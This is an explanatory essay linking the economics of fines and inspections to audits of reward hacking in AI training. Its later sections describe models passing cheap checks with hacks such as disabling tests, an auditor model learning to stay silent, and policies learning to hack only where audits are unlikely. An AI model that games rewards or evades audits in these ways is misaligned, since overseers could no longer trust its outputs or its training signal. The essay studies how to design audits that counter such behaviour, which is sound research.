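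Courts may also convict less often as penalties rise. *The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) summarises the economist James Andreoni's 1991 argument that jurors worry about punishing an innocent person, so an extreme penalty makes them less willing to convict. Suppose that inspectors catch 5% of violators and that the chance of conviction falls steadily from 100% for a tiny fine to zero for a fine of £4,000. With a £1,000 fine, courts convict 75% of the violators who are caught, and the expected fine is £37.50. With a £2,000 fine, they convict half, and the expected fine is £50. With a £3,000 fine, the expected fine falls back to £37.50. Under these assumptions the town should stop at £2,000 even if residents own much more.

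People may also object to a severe penalty when nobody doubts that the violator is guilty. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of double parking that does $10 of harm. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught gives an expected fine of $10, but most people would think the fine outrageous, and even $100 might seem unfair. If $100 is the limit, the chance of being caught has to be 10% for the expected fine to equal the harm.

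They add a term to the standard model for how the public feels about each punishment. In their numerical example, a violation does $1,000 of harm, gains are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and the largest possible fine is $10,000. People think $1,500 is the right fine, and their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from it. That discomfort is equivalent to losing $225 when a violator goes unpunished and $7,225 when a violator is fined $10,000.

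Without the fairness term, the best policy is a fine of $10,000 with an 8% chance of detection. With it, the best policy is a fine of $3,827 with a 17% chance. The expected fine falls from $800 to $651, because each unit of enforcement deters less when the fine is lower. For the same reason, the term can lower the best chance of detection in other cases, so accounting for fairness doesn't always mean more checks.

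Polinsky and Shavell chose these numbers for illustration. How much fairness matters in practice depends on how strongly people feel about it, which is an empirical question. Fairness can also affect detection, since witnesses may be more willing to help if they think the punishment is reasonable.

### Inspectors who earn a reward for each detection

So far the enforcer has chosen the penalty and the inspection rate separately. In many settings someone else does the inspecting, and the size of the penalty can change how hard they look.

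Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, consider an authority that hires an inspector and can see only how many violators the inspector catches. It can't see how many people the inspector checked or how many broke the rule. An inspector who checks with probability p catches

D(p) = p × (1 − G(p × F))

violators per resident, where G(p × F) is the share of people whose gain is no more than the expected fine. When p is zero, the inspector catches nobody. When p is high, few people violate, so there are few to catch. The count is usually highest somewhere in between.

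In the town of 1,000, gains range from £0 to £200 and the fine is £1,000. At an inspection rate of 8%, the expected fine is £80, 600 residents violate, and the inspector catches 48. At 12%, the expected fine is £120, 400 violate, and the inspector again catches 48. If the town pays by the number caught, both rates earn the same reward, so an inspector who finds the work tiring prefers 8%. The number caught peaks at 10%, and no payment based on it can make the inspector check more often, because for every higher rate a lower one produces the same number with less work. At least 500 people therefore violate, however much the town pays.

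Raising the fine can't deter any more people. At £2,000 the peak moves to 5%, where the expected fine is still £100 and 500 people still violate. The town does pay for half as many inspections.

Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest that a higher fine could even weaken deterrence, depending on how gains vary. But in their examples of a rising fine, the lowest achievable violation rate stays the same. This is because the count is x × (1 − G(x)) / F, where x is the expected fine p × F. Changing F rescales the count but doesn't change the x at which it peaks, so when there is one peak, the highest expected fine the town can induce is the same for every F.

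Some inspectors want to reduce violations for their own reasons. An inspector who dislikes crime enough will choose a checking rate of 12% over 8%, because both produce the same number of detections and fewer people break the rule at 12%. A larger reward per detection then has the opposite effect, because the inspector can collect more of it by checking less and letting violations rise.

The result depends on the authority seeing only the count, which is plausible for doping or drug dealing. If victims report violations, or if the authority can survey a sample of residents itself, it can tell 400 violators from 600 and reward the inspector accordingly.

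### An auditor that learns when to check

Agarwal and colleagues find a similar link between penalty and checking in AI training. In their solver-auditor game, training favours sound answers at a given audit rate when p × (r_A − r_M) > Ω. But training also changes the auditor, which receives r_catch for catching an unsound answer, loses r_fp for wrongly flagging a sound one, and pays r_audit for every audit. If a share a of the answers are sound, the average return from an audit is

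(1 − a) × r_catch − a × r_fp − r_audit.

When this is positive, training makes audits more frequent, and when it is negative, less frequent. There is one point, apart from extreme cases, at which training pushes neither model in either direction:

a = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) and p = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose Ω is 1 and the gap between the solver's rewards is 4, so the audit rate is 25%. If the auditor receives 1 for a catch, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for every audit, then 60% of answers are sound. Doubling the gap to 8 cuts the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of sound answers at 60%. Tripling the reward for a catch raises that share to about 83%.

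The harsher penalty pushes the solver towards sound answers at first. Then most audits find nothing and only lower the auditor's reward, so training makes them rarer until the solver's incentive is no stronger than before. This can't happen in Becker's model, because the state commits to a fixed p. The same is true of a training program that audits a fixed share of outputs at random, so the problem arises only when the auditor's behaviour responds to what it finds.

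Agarwal and colleagues show that the balance point is generally not stable, so training may not settle there. They address this by changing the rewards throughout training. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent. Each outcome had a score: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let through, 0.5 for a wrong one that it caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that got past the auditor.

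A controller chose among eight sets of rewards. After each choice, the solver and then the auditor trained for 75 steps each, and the controller measured the average score on separate problems. It tended to pick the sets that had recently scored well, while still trying the others. After 80 rounds, wrong programs had fallen from 61.9% to 28.6% of all the solver's outputs, including those in which it declined to answer. Their share ended at 59.8% with one reasonable set of rewards fixed throughout, 60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards, and 62.2% when only the solver trained.

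The run with the reasonable fixed rewards comes closest to demonstrating the theory. As the solver improved, the auditor almost stopped checking, and by round 46 it stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Silence was safe because the auditor earned 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program and lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one. But no run changed only the solver's penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a harsher penalty reduces auditing. One of the controller's eight options nearly doubled the penalty for a caught error, and it ended with the second-lowest estimated score. The option with the lightest penalty had the highest. However, all eight estimates were within 0.02 of one another, too close to tell apart.

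The improvement also came partly from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined and on 58% of all problems, so it was mostly declining problems it would have failed. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs fell from 84% under the right-or-wrong rewards to about 57%. But the solver solved fewer problems in total, and its average score there was lower than the untrained model's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck.

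To keep the auditor from staying silent about errors, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a fixed random share of the answers it doesn't flag to a more reliable judge. The auditor can't know which answers the judge will see, and it loses reward for any error the judge finds. Staying silent therefore can't lower the chance of detection below a fixed minimum. The penalty still has to be large enough to outweigh Ω at that rate, and the auditor must not flag sound answers so often that they lose as much reward as unsound ones.

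## Allowing for risk aversion and wrongful penalties

Most people would rather lose £100 for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and they model it by assuming that each additional pound adds less utility, or value to the person, than the one before. A common choice is logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from £5,000 to £10,000 adds as much as going from £10,000 to £20,000.

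Risk aversion makes a large fine more frightening, which helps an enforcer who checks rarely. But it also means that a large fine harms anyone who pays it or lives with the risk of paying it. This harm doesn't occur if nobody breaks the rules and inspectors never make mistakes.

### Less checking for the same deterrence

Suppose that a resident of the town owns W and could gain g from a violation. With a utility function U, the resident complies if

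U(W) ≥ (1 − p) × U(W + g) + p × U(W + g − F).

The left side is the utility of complying, and the right side is the average utility of violating. With logarithmic utility, this becomes

p ≥ ln[(W + g) / W] / ln[(W + g) / (W + g − F)].

Suppose someone with £10,000 could gain £100 by breaking a rule. If they were risk neutral, a £2,000 fine would deter them at an inspection rate of 5%. With logarithmic utility, about 4.5% is enough. The difference is proportionally much larger for a £9,000 fine, which deters a risk-neutral person at 1.1% and someone with logarithmic utility at about 0.45%.

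The expected fine is therefore no longer the same for every combination that deters. It is £90 when the fine is £2,000 and £40 when the fine is £9,000. With a fine of £10,100, which would take the person's gain and everything else they own, any probability above zero would deter them, because losing everything is infinitely bad under logarithmic utility, though few people would take that prediction literally.

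Risk aversion also lowers the fine needed at a fixed inspection rate. At a 5% rate, deterring the £100 violation takes a fine of about £1,820 instead of £2,000.

### The cost of risk to people who still violate

If everyone complies, nobody pays these fines, so the town can choose the largest one and inspect almost nobody without imposing risk on anyone. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the same holds when the law punishes only people who fall below some standard of care, provided that everyone meets the standard and the authorities make no mistakes.

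If some people go on violating, however, the best fine may be below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) first proved this in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, using a model in which people have one of two levels of gain. In a version for the town, 900 residents would gain £100 from a violation and 100 would gain £500. Each violation does £200 of harm, so the town wants to deter the 900 but not the 100. Everyone owns £10,000 and has logarithmic utility, and the law lets people keep £1,000, so the largest possible fine is £9,000.

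If the town could tell who the 100 were, it would exempt them. Since it can't, they violate and risk the fine. With a £9,000 fine and an inspection rate of 0.45%, each of them would make a certain payment of about £91 to avoid the risk. The town collects £40 from each on average. The other £51 is a cost to the violator that benefits nobody.

The table gives the totals for several fines, each with the lowest inspection rate that deters the 900. Inspections cost £50 each, as before.

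| Fine | Inspection rate | Cost of inspections | Cost of risk to the 100 violators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 49.75% | £24,875 | £48 | £24,923 |
| £2,000 | 4.51% | £2,255 | £939 | £3,193 |
| £3,000 | 2.82% | £1,412 | £1,457 | £2,869 |
| £5,000 | 1.46% | £728 | £2,560 | £3,288 |
| £9,000 | 0.45% | £224 | £5,091 | £5,315 |

The town does best with a fine of about £3,000, a third of the most it could impose. Raising the fine further saves a few hundred pounds on inspections but harms the 100 by more than that.

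The short proof of the maximal-fine result fails when people are risk-averse, because it keeps the expected fine constant. Keeping deterrence constant now means letting the expected fine fall, so the state collects less from each violator and has to raise taxes to make up the difference. Polinsky and Shavell describe this lost revenue as the sign that a fine has become a costly punishment rather than just a transfer of money.

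Let p(F) be the inspection rate that keeps deterrence constant at a fine F, C the cost of inspections, n the number of people who still violate, and R(F) the cost of risk to each of them. The town should lower its fine as long as

n × (fall in R) > rise in C.

With 10 violators instead of 100, the £9,000 fine would cost £733 in total and the £3,000 fine £1,557, so the town should go back to the larger fine. The cost of checking also matters. Polinsky and Shavell note that if raising the probability of catching violators is cheap enough, and people are not too poor, the best fine must be below the maximum. If inspections were free, the town could check everyone and charge a fine equal to the harm, and nobody would face uncertainty.

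If violators could insure against fines at a fair price, they would buy full cover and then behave as if they were risk neutral. This would remove both the cost of risk and the additional deterrence, so the £9,000 fine would again need an inspection rate of 1.1%.

### Deterring everyone to spare them the risk

In the example, the violations by the 100 were worth the harm they caused. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) shows that the argument still holds when no violation is worth its harm, as with tax evasion and many common crimes. Catching enough people to deter everyone may cost too much, and those who remain undeterred still bear risk.

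But the town can reduce that risk either by lowering the fine or by checking so much that nobody violates.

If the harm in the example is raised to £500, the 100 gain exactly as much as they cost others. A risk-neutral town with risk-neutral residents would not deter them, because that would take an inspection rate of 5.6% and prevent no net harm. It would set the £9,000 fine and an inspection rate of 1.1%, at a cost of £556. With logarithmic utility, deterring everyone takes an inspection rate of only 2.5% and costs £1,254, while leaving the 100 undeterred costs at least £2,867 in inspections and risk. The town should therefore deter everyone, and since nobody will pay the fine, it should use the highest fine.

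Kaplow gives two examples that differ only in how expensive it is to raise the probability. If the amounts are scaled so that each act does $1,000 of harm, 90% of people would gain $100 from the act and the other 10% would gain $1,000. Everyone starts with $12,000. Instead of logarithmic utility, Kaplow uses a utility function in which a person's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth.

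When checks are very cheap, the best policy for risk-neutral people is a fine of $12,010 and a probability of 0.83%, which deters only the low-gain group. For risk-averse people, the best policy is a fine of $13,000 and a probability of 3.94%, which deters everybody. The fine for risk-averse people is higher because the state can take everything people have, and they have more when nobody is doing harm.

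When the cost of checking rises steeply, deterring everyone is not worthwhile because it would cost more than $940 a person. The best policy for risk-averse people is then a fine of $9,840 with a probability of 0.6%, although the state could charge about $11,900. The larger fine would deter the low-gain group at a probability of about 0.44% and cut the cost of enforcement from about 51 cents a person to 15. But the high-gain group would bear more risk, and the cost of that risk, averaged over the whole population, would rise from about $4.10 a person to $4.77. The lower fine is therefore better by about 31 cents a person.

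The fine and the probability of a check are both lower in that policy than in the risk-neutral one, so risk aversion doesn't always mean a smaller fine with more checking. People who fear the fine more are easier to deter, so the state can reduce both.

Most fines are far below what violators own, which fits the theory, but Kaplow doubts that risk can justify fines as small as the usual ones. The table for the town supports him, since raising the fine from £200 to £2,000 adds about £9 of risk for each violator and saves more than £22,000 on inspections. Risk aversion is a good reason not to take 90% of someone's wealth, but it does little to explain why the fine for double parking is only $30.

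### Why the argument reverses for prison

Prison costs the state money and brings in no revenue, and this changes the effect of risk aversion. Suppose people mind each additional year in prison more than the one before, so they would rather serve one year for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of ten years. If the state lengthens the sentence, it can lower the probability of punishment more than proportionally without weakening deterrence. The average time people spend in prison falls, and the state spends less on both police and prisons. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that this makes the case for the longest sentence stronger than it would be if people were risk-neutral.

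They think the opposite attitude is more realistic, though. The first year may be the worst, because it brings the stigma of having been in prison, and people care less about years that are far off. Doubling a sentence then less than doubles the threat. To keep deterrence constant, the state could lower the probability of punishment only by less than half, so it would fill more prison places on average, and the best sentence may well be below the maximum.

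### When inspectors make mistakes

So far, only violators have paid fines. Suppose now that an inspector misses a violation with probability m and wrongly finds one with probability e. These are the miss rate and the false-positive rate, and both apply only to people who get an inspection. Someone who violates faces an expected fine of p × (1 − m) × F, and someone who complies faces p × e × F. For a risk-neutral person, the threat is the difference between the two, so the person complies only if

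g ≤ p × (1 − m − e) × F.

False positives weaken deterrence as much as misses do, as the economist Ivan Png emphasised in 1986, because someone who may be fined even for complying has less to lose by breaking the rule. If inspectors decided whether to report a violation by tossing a coin, m and e would both be one half, and no fine, however large, would deter anyone.

Suppose m is 10% and e is 5%. To deter a £100 violation with a £2,000 fine, the town now needs an inspection rate of 5.9% instead of 5%. Honest residents pay an average of £5.88 each in wrongful fines. Raising the fine and lowering the inspection rate in proportion doesn't change this average, so the highest fine is still best if everyone is risk neutral. Polinsky and Shavell call this result somewhat surprising.

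This result no longer holds when residents are risk-averse. The next table gives the town's costs when all 1,000 residents comply, and each has £10,000, logarithmic utility, and could gain £100 by not complying.

| Fine | Inspection rate | Innocent people fined in 100 rounds | Cost of inspections | Cost of risk to the innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 5.31% | 265 | £2,654 | £612 | £3,267 |
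| £4,000 | 2.32% | 116 | £1,162 | £1,286 | £2,447 |
| £9,000 | 0.53% | 26 | £265 | £3,709 | £3,974 |

Although nobody in this town breaks the rule, a fine of £4,000 is better than the largest fine, £9,000. Under the largest fine, inspectors punish far fewer innocent people, but each one punished loses 90% of what they own, and everyone else faces that risk. If inspectors made no mistakes, the largest fine would be the cheapest, since inspections would be the town's only cost.

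Polinsky and Shavell think that concern for honest people can lower the best fine substantially, because honest people usually outnumber violators by a wide margin. Block and Sidak apply the point to price fixing in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*. They argue against threatening price fixers with enormous penalties that the authorities will almost never impose, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake vigorous competition for collusion.

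The town could also spend money on better inspections instead of more inspections. Cutting either kind of mistake increases deterrence. Under a stricter standard of proof, inspectors usually accuse fewer people wrongly but miss more violations. If the town moved from m = 10% and e = 5% to m = 14% and e = 1%, the sum would stay at 15%, so a risk-neutral person would be deterred just as much. But the chance that an honest resident has to pay would drop by four fifths.

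Wrongful penalties can also change what honest people do. If inspectors might wrongly accuse people of careless driving, some may drive too cautiously or stop driving. Some people also break rules by accident, by forgetting a parking meter or misreading a tax form. Kaplow treats them much like the undeterred violators in his model. A larger fine hardly changes their behaviour but exposes them to a larger loss, so it may be better to check more often and set smaller fines.

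### When an extreme result almost proves guilt

The economist James Mirrlees seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 1974. He studied an employer who can see a worker's output, which depends partly on luck, but not the worker's effort. If the employer could see effort, the ideal contract for a risk-averse worker would pay a fixed wage for doing the job properly, and the employer would bear all the risk from luck. Mirrlees showed that a contract based on output alone can come as close to this ideal as you like. The employer pays the fixed wage unless output is disastrously low, and then imposes an extremely severe penalty.

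Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, sketches the proof for normally distributed output. The further output falls into the lower tail, the stronger the evidence of shirking. The numbers below illustrate this for a worker whose average output falls by one standard deviation if he shirks. The penalty and the loss are measured in utility, which already accounts for risk aversion, and are relative to the worker's gain from shirking.

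| Punish output this far below the honest average | Chance if honest | Chance if shirking | Ratio | Penalty needed | Average loss to an honest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 | 7 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 47 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 760 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 | 32,000 | 0.9% |

The last column is 1 / (r − 1), where r is the ratio of the two chances. The employer has to make up this loss with a higher wage. As the threshold moves outwards, r grows without limit and the loss shrinks towards zero, even though the penalty becomes very large.

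By the same formula, the town with imperfect inspectors could not do this. An inspector catches a violator 90% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest resident 5% of the time, so r is 18 and honest residents lose, on average, utility equal to about 6% of the gain from a violation. A larger fine with fewer inspections leaves r at 18, because each inspection is as fallible as before. In Mirrlees's model, the employer punishes less often by acting only on stronger evidence, so the punishments are also better aimed.

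If the inspectors never accused an honest person, r would be infinite and honest residents would lose nothing. Holmstrom (1979) makes this point about a monitor that detects any shirking with some positive probability. He considers this case of limited interest because such a monitor is nearly as good as watching the worker directly.

Mirrlees's result depends on several assumptions:

- The employer can impose penalties of any size, and the worker's utility can fall without limit. A ceiling on what the worker can lose stops the process at some row of the table.
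- Low output becomes an ever more reliable sign of shirking as it gets lower. Müller (1997), in *The Mirrlees-Problem Revisited*, shows that the result extends beyond Mirrlees's own case to any distribution that has this property and also meets a technical convexity condition. The gamma, beta and Weibull distributions are among them.
- The employer commits to carrying out the penalty. Under the best contract the worker does the job properly, so the employer knows that anyone it punishes was simply unlucky.

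The assumption that extreme results are reliable is the most fragile in practice. Suppose that one output record in a thousand shows zero because of a clerical error, whoever the worker is. Then nearly all of an honest worker's disastrous results are errors. In the example, the ratio climbs to about 10 when the threshold is a little under three standard deviations, then falls as the errors outnumber the real evidence. At four standard deviations it is only about 2.3. The employer would have to know the far tail of the distribution precisely, where there is the least data.

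### Do people respond to tiny probabilities?

All of these calculations assume that people multiply utilities by probabilities, even when the probability is 0.45%. This theory, called expected utility, has a poor record. Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite their earlier work on tax evasion, where its predictions were wrong by a factor of up to 100. Under plausible assumptions, it also predicts that people evade less tax when tax rates rise, which is the opposite of what happens.

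But the maximal-fine result also holds in the two alternative theories they examined, so misjudged probabilities alone don't rule out rare checks with large fines. If residents exaggerate small probabilities, rare checks deter more than the town expects. The danger is that residents ignore small probabilities altogether. If they treat any chance below 1% as zero, a £9,000 fine with a 0.45% chance of inspection deters nobody. The town then has to inspect at least 1% of residents, and at that rate a fine of about £6,400 is enough.

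Criminologists compare the certainty of being caught with the severity of the punishment, and researchers applied this comparison to AI training in 2026. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment deters criminals poorly if they think there is only a slim chance of getting caught. One reason is that they know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

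In *Deterrence*, Nagin bases this view partly on a few studies he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, young people did not commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and faced adult courts. But a study of California's "three strikes" law found that people with two strikes, who faced a very long sentence for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Even so, the additional prison time probably cost far more than the prevented crimes were worth.

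Short, near-certain punishments did better. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short jail term gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, if anything, but a penalty still has to be unpleasant enough to matter.

This evidence concerns crime and prison, and none of these studies tested Becker's idea of combining a lower probability of punishment with a higher penalty. A company deciding whether to dump waste may consider the size of a fine more carefully than a car thief considers the length of a sentence. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that severity can always replace certainty one for one.

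Nagin's explanation also applies to fines. Getting caught can bring losses that the court doesn't set, such as the disapproval of friends and family or the loss of a job, and these may exceed the official penalty. Suppose someone who is caught faces a £500 fine and damage to their reputation equivalent to another £500. If the chance of being caught is 10%, a risk-neutral person faces an average loss of £100. If the town cuts the chance to 1% and raises the fine tenfold to £5,000, the average loss falls to £55, because the damage to reputation hasn't grown with the fine. The town would need a fine of £9,500 to bring the average loss back to £100.

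## Weighting audited examples in training so that the average update is right

The effect of a fine depends on what people expect, so the town has to consider how residents feel about risk and whether they believe the inspection rate. Training doesn't have these problems, because an update depends on the rewards that outputs actually receive. But the cheap check gives a hack and a correct answer the same reward. Audits cost money, so the first question is whether the data that training already produces is enough to tell the two apart.

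### What the cheap check can't tell anyone

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can do this reliably. They assume that the cheap check accepts every correct output and also some incorrect ones. They also assume a very complete training record, with every prompt, output and verdict, the policy's parameters, the probability it gives each output, and the gradients. For any method that uses only this record, they show three limits:

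- **Detection.** It can't reliably tell whether the passing outputs include any hacks.
- **Identification.** Even if it is certain that there are hacks, it can't reliably tell which passing outputs they are.
- **Control.** It can't guarantee to make hacks less likely without also making correct outputs less likely.

The proofs use a hypothetical answer key that lists which passing outputs are actually correct. Training never uses this key. Suppose a prompt has two passing outputs, A and B. Under one possible key, A is correct and B is a hack, and under the other, the reverse is true.

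If we run the training twice with the same random numbers, once with each key as the truth, both runs start from the same policy and sample the same output. The cheap check returns the same verdict, so the program makes the same update. The next step therefore starts from the same policy in both runs, and the two records stay identical however long training lasts.

Since the records match, any method that uses only them must do the same thing in both runs. If it labels A as correct, it is right under one key and wrong under the other. Its chances of error under the two keys add up to 1, so under at least one key it has at least a 50% chance of error. If it changes the update to make B less likely, it suppresses a hack under one key and a correct answer under the other. The earlier comparison between a world with hacks and one without gives the proof for detection.

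These limits apply to guarantees, and a method may still do well on a particular task. Training sometimes improves correctness by itself. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy that chose among fixed responses. The reward rose in every run, but correctness depended on how many of the passing responses were hacks at the start. Correctness rose when 10% were hacks, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

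A common safeguard has the same weakness. Many training programs subtract a penalty β × K from the reward, where K, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If a share s of outputs passes at the start, Moya and colleagues show that K can't exceed (1 − s) / β in an idealised version of training. The probability of a hack then changes by at most √(K/2). With s = 0.5 and β = 10, that probability stays within about 16 percentage points of its starting value. The penalty limits how much hacking can grow but doesn't reduce it.

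Khalifa and colleagues ran into this problem when they prepared worked examples for Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which a model can edit both the problem and the test. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, for about 16,000 solutions and kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. That left 15,599 solutions, of which nearly 190 were hacks. The filter couldn't remove them because a solution that disables the test also passes it.

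The argument fails if any information rules out one of the two keys. Demonstrations can provide such information. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that adds a reward learned from examples of good behaviour. In Countdown-Code, a model trained this way hacked very little and solved nearly as many problems as a model trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the examples contained hacks. The method still needs examples that mostly show the right behaviour. An audit provides the information directly, because auditing A rules out every key that gives A the wrong label.

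### The rewards in Countdown-Code

Countdown-Code suits experiments on audits because it has a loophole and an exact, quick way to detect when a model uses it. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most test tasks lack one or the other. In maths problems with known answers, passing the check is nearly the same as solving the problem. Large software projects have many loopholes, but judging the work is slow and sometimes subjective.

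The audit has to check which numbers the model used as well as the result, because a model could otherwise write the target itself as its answer. Li and colleagues used these rewards:

| Output | Cheap check | Reward without an audit | Reward if every passing output gets an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | passes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hack | passes | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | fails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
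| Output in the wrong format | fails | 0 | 0 |

The reward for passing, a, is 1.2, and the correction value, c, which a caught hack should get, is −0.8. Li and colleagues chose −0.8 so that the reward for an honest failure, 0.2, would be halfway between the two.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose that the program audits each passing output with probability p = 0.28 and gives −0.8 to the hacks it catches. The other 72% of hacks keep their 1.2. The average reward for a hack is then

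0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−0.8) = 0.64,

which is still much more than an honest failure gets. For the average to be c, a caught hack needs a lower reward, x, such that (1 − p) × a + p × x = c. Solving for x gives

x = a + (c − a) / p.

To check this, let m be 1 if the program audits the output and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of m is p. The reward for a hack and its average are

r = a + (m / p) × (c − a),

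E[r] = a + (p / p) × (c − a) = c.

In Countdown-Code, the reward for a caught hack is 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) / 0.28 = −5.94. Out of 100 hacks, the program catches 28 on average, and their rewards add up to −166.4. The rewards for the other 72 add up to 86.4. The total is −80, or −0.8 per hack, the same average as if the program had audited all 100.

The weight has to apply to the change in reward, c − a, because the caught hacks also have to make up for the 1.2 that each undetected hack keeps. Dividing c itself by p would give a caught hack −0.8 / 0.28 = −2.86, and the average would be about 0.06.

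The program can audit some outputs more often than others without changing the average, as long as it adjusts each weight to match the audit probability. If it audits one hack with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, it gives the first −2.8 and the second −18.8 when it catches them, and both average −0.8.

Statisticians use the same method in surveys. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed estimating a total by dividing each sampled value by p, the probability of including it in the sample. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls the factor 1/p the design weight. Suppose a region has two large factories that each produce 500 tonnes of waste and 100 small ones that each produce 10 tonnes. A survey covers both large factories and one in ten of the small ones. The ten small factories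 in the sample produce 100 tonnes, which is multiplied by the weight of 10 to give 1,000. Adding the 1,000 tonnes from the large factories gives the correct total of 2,000.

Moya and colleagues apply the weight to the gradient, which corrects the update but not the rewards. To estimate the direction in which hacks become more likely, they divide each caught hack's gradient by its probability of being audited, add the results, and divide the sum by the total number of outputs, audited or not. For example, if a batch of 256 outputs contains 65 hacks and the program audits 28% of passing outputs, it catches about 18 hacks. Each is weighted by 1/0.28, or about 3.57, so together they count as about 65.

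Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the weighted reward of −5.94, starting when about a quarter of its outputs were hacks. In all three runs, hacks made up less than 1% of outputs in the last ten of 40 steps. One of the runs used 1,341 audits, while a run that audited every passing output used 5,089.

### The same factor as in the rule for fines

The rule for the best fine, F = h / p, also divides by the probability of detection. In Countdown-Code, the program divides the intended change in reward, −2, by 0.28 and gets −7.14. Adding this to the pass reward of 1.2 gives −5.94.

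Fines and training weights both use the factor 1/p, but for different purposes. In the rule for fines, 1/p raises the loss a firm expects before it acts, so the firm has to know p at least roughly. In training, the program applies the weight after the policy has produced its outputs, so that the average update over caught and undetected hacks is correct. The policy doesn't need to know p, or that caught hacks get −5.94.

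The town also had to worry about residents who own too little to pay. A reward has no such limit because it is only a number in a program. At p = 0.01, a caught hack would get −198.8, and the average would still be −0.8. Any limit on the effect of that number has to come from how the training algorithm uses it.

### When the average comes out wrong

The calculation assumes that every passing output has some chance of being audited, that this chance is known, and that the audit is accurate.

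Suppose that the program never audits outputs longer than 2,000 tokens because they take too long to check. Hacks in long outputs always keep their reward of 1.2, while hacks in short outputs average −0.8. No weight on the short outputs can compensate, so the updates favour hacks in long outputs. Auditing one long output in 100, and giving each audited one a weight of 100, would fix the average.

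The program also has to divide by the true probability that an output's audit is completed. Suppose it selects 28% of passing outputs, but half of the audits crash and it treats those outputs as unaudited. The true probability is 14%, and the average reward for a hack is 1.2 − 0.14 × 7.14 = 0.2. Hacks then do as well as honest failures, so training pushes against them much less than intended. The program should divide by 0.14 if crashes are equally likely for all outputs. If hacks crash the audit more often than correct answers do, using a single corrected probability for all outputs is also wrong.

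Audit mistakes have the same effect as inspectors' mistakes. If an audit misses 10% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, hacks average 1.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6 and correct answers average 1.2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.1. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7, a factor of 0.85, which is the same 1 − m − e that weakened the town's threat. The audit probability doesn't affect these averages, but it affects individual cases, since a wrongly flagged correct answer gets the full −5.94.

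Consistent audit mistakes are worse than random ones. If the audit in Countdown-Code didn't check which numbers the model had used, writing the target as the answer would always pass and always keep its reward of 1.2. Updates would then move the policy from the hacks that audits catch to the one they can't. Li and colleagues assume reliable audits and warn that a policy would learn to exploit blind spots, but they haven't tested an imperfect audit.

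The weight also doesn't help with correct answers that the cheap check rejects, because nobody audits outputs that fail it. Moya and colleagues assume there are no such answers. They show that without this assumption, total correctness can fall even while hacks become rarer, because the policy may be producing fewer of these correct answers.

### Why the policy must not foresee the audit

An audit also has to be unpredictable. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains why, using an idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls counterfactual oversight. After a system has given its answers in many cases, people pick a random few of them to label and use as training data. If the system can't predict which cases they will pick, Christiano argues, there can't be any "noticeable difference between the training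 and test data". A system that behaves well on the cases people check must then behave well on the others too.

Suppose instead that the program decides in advance which 28% of prompts to audit, and that those prompts happen to mention a longer time limit. The chance of an audit is then 1 for those prompts and 0 for the rest. Hacks may still average −0.8 across all prompts at first. But each update discourages hacks when the time limit is long, where they get −5.94, and encourages them when it is short, where they get 1.2. The policy can learn to hack only when the limit is short, without anything like a plan to avoid audits.

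The policy can safely know that some outputs are less likely to be audited than others. A smaller audit probability brings a larger weight, so hacking earns no more reward on average. But the policy must have no information about the result of the random draw itself. This is easy to ensure in GRPO, because the program can finish generating the whole batch and run the simpler check before it draws the random numbers that decide which outputs to audit.

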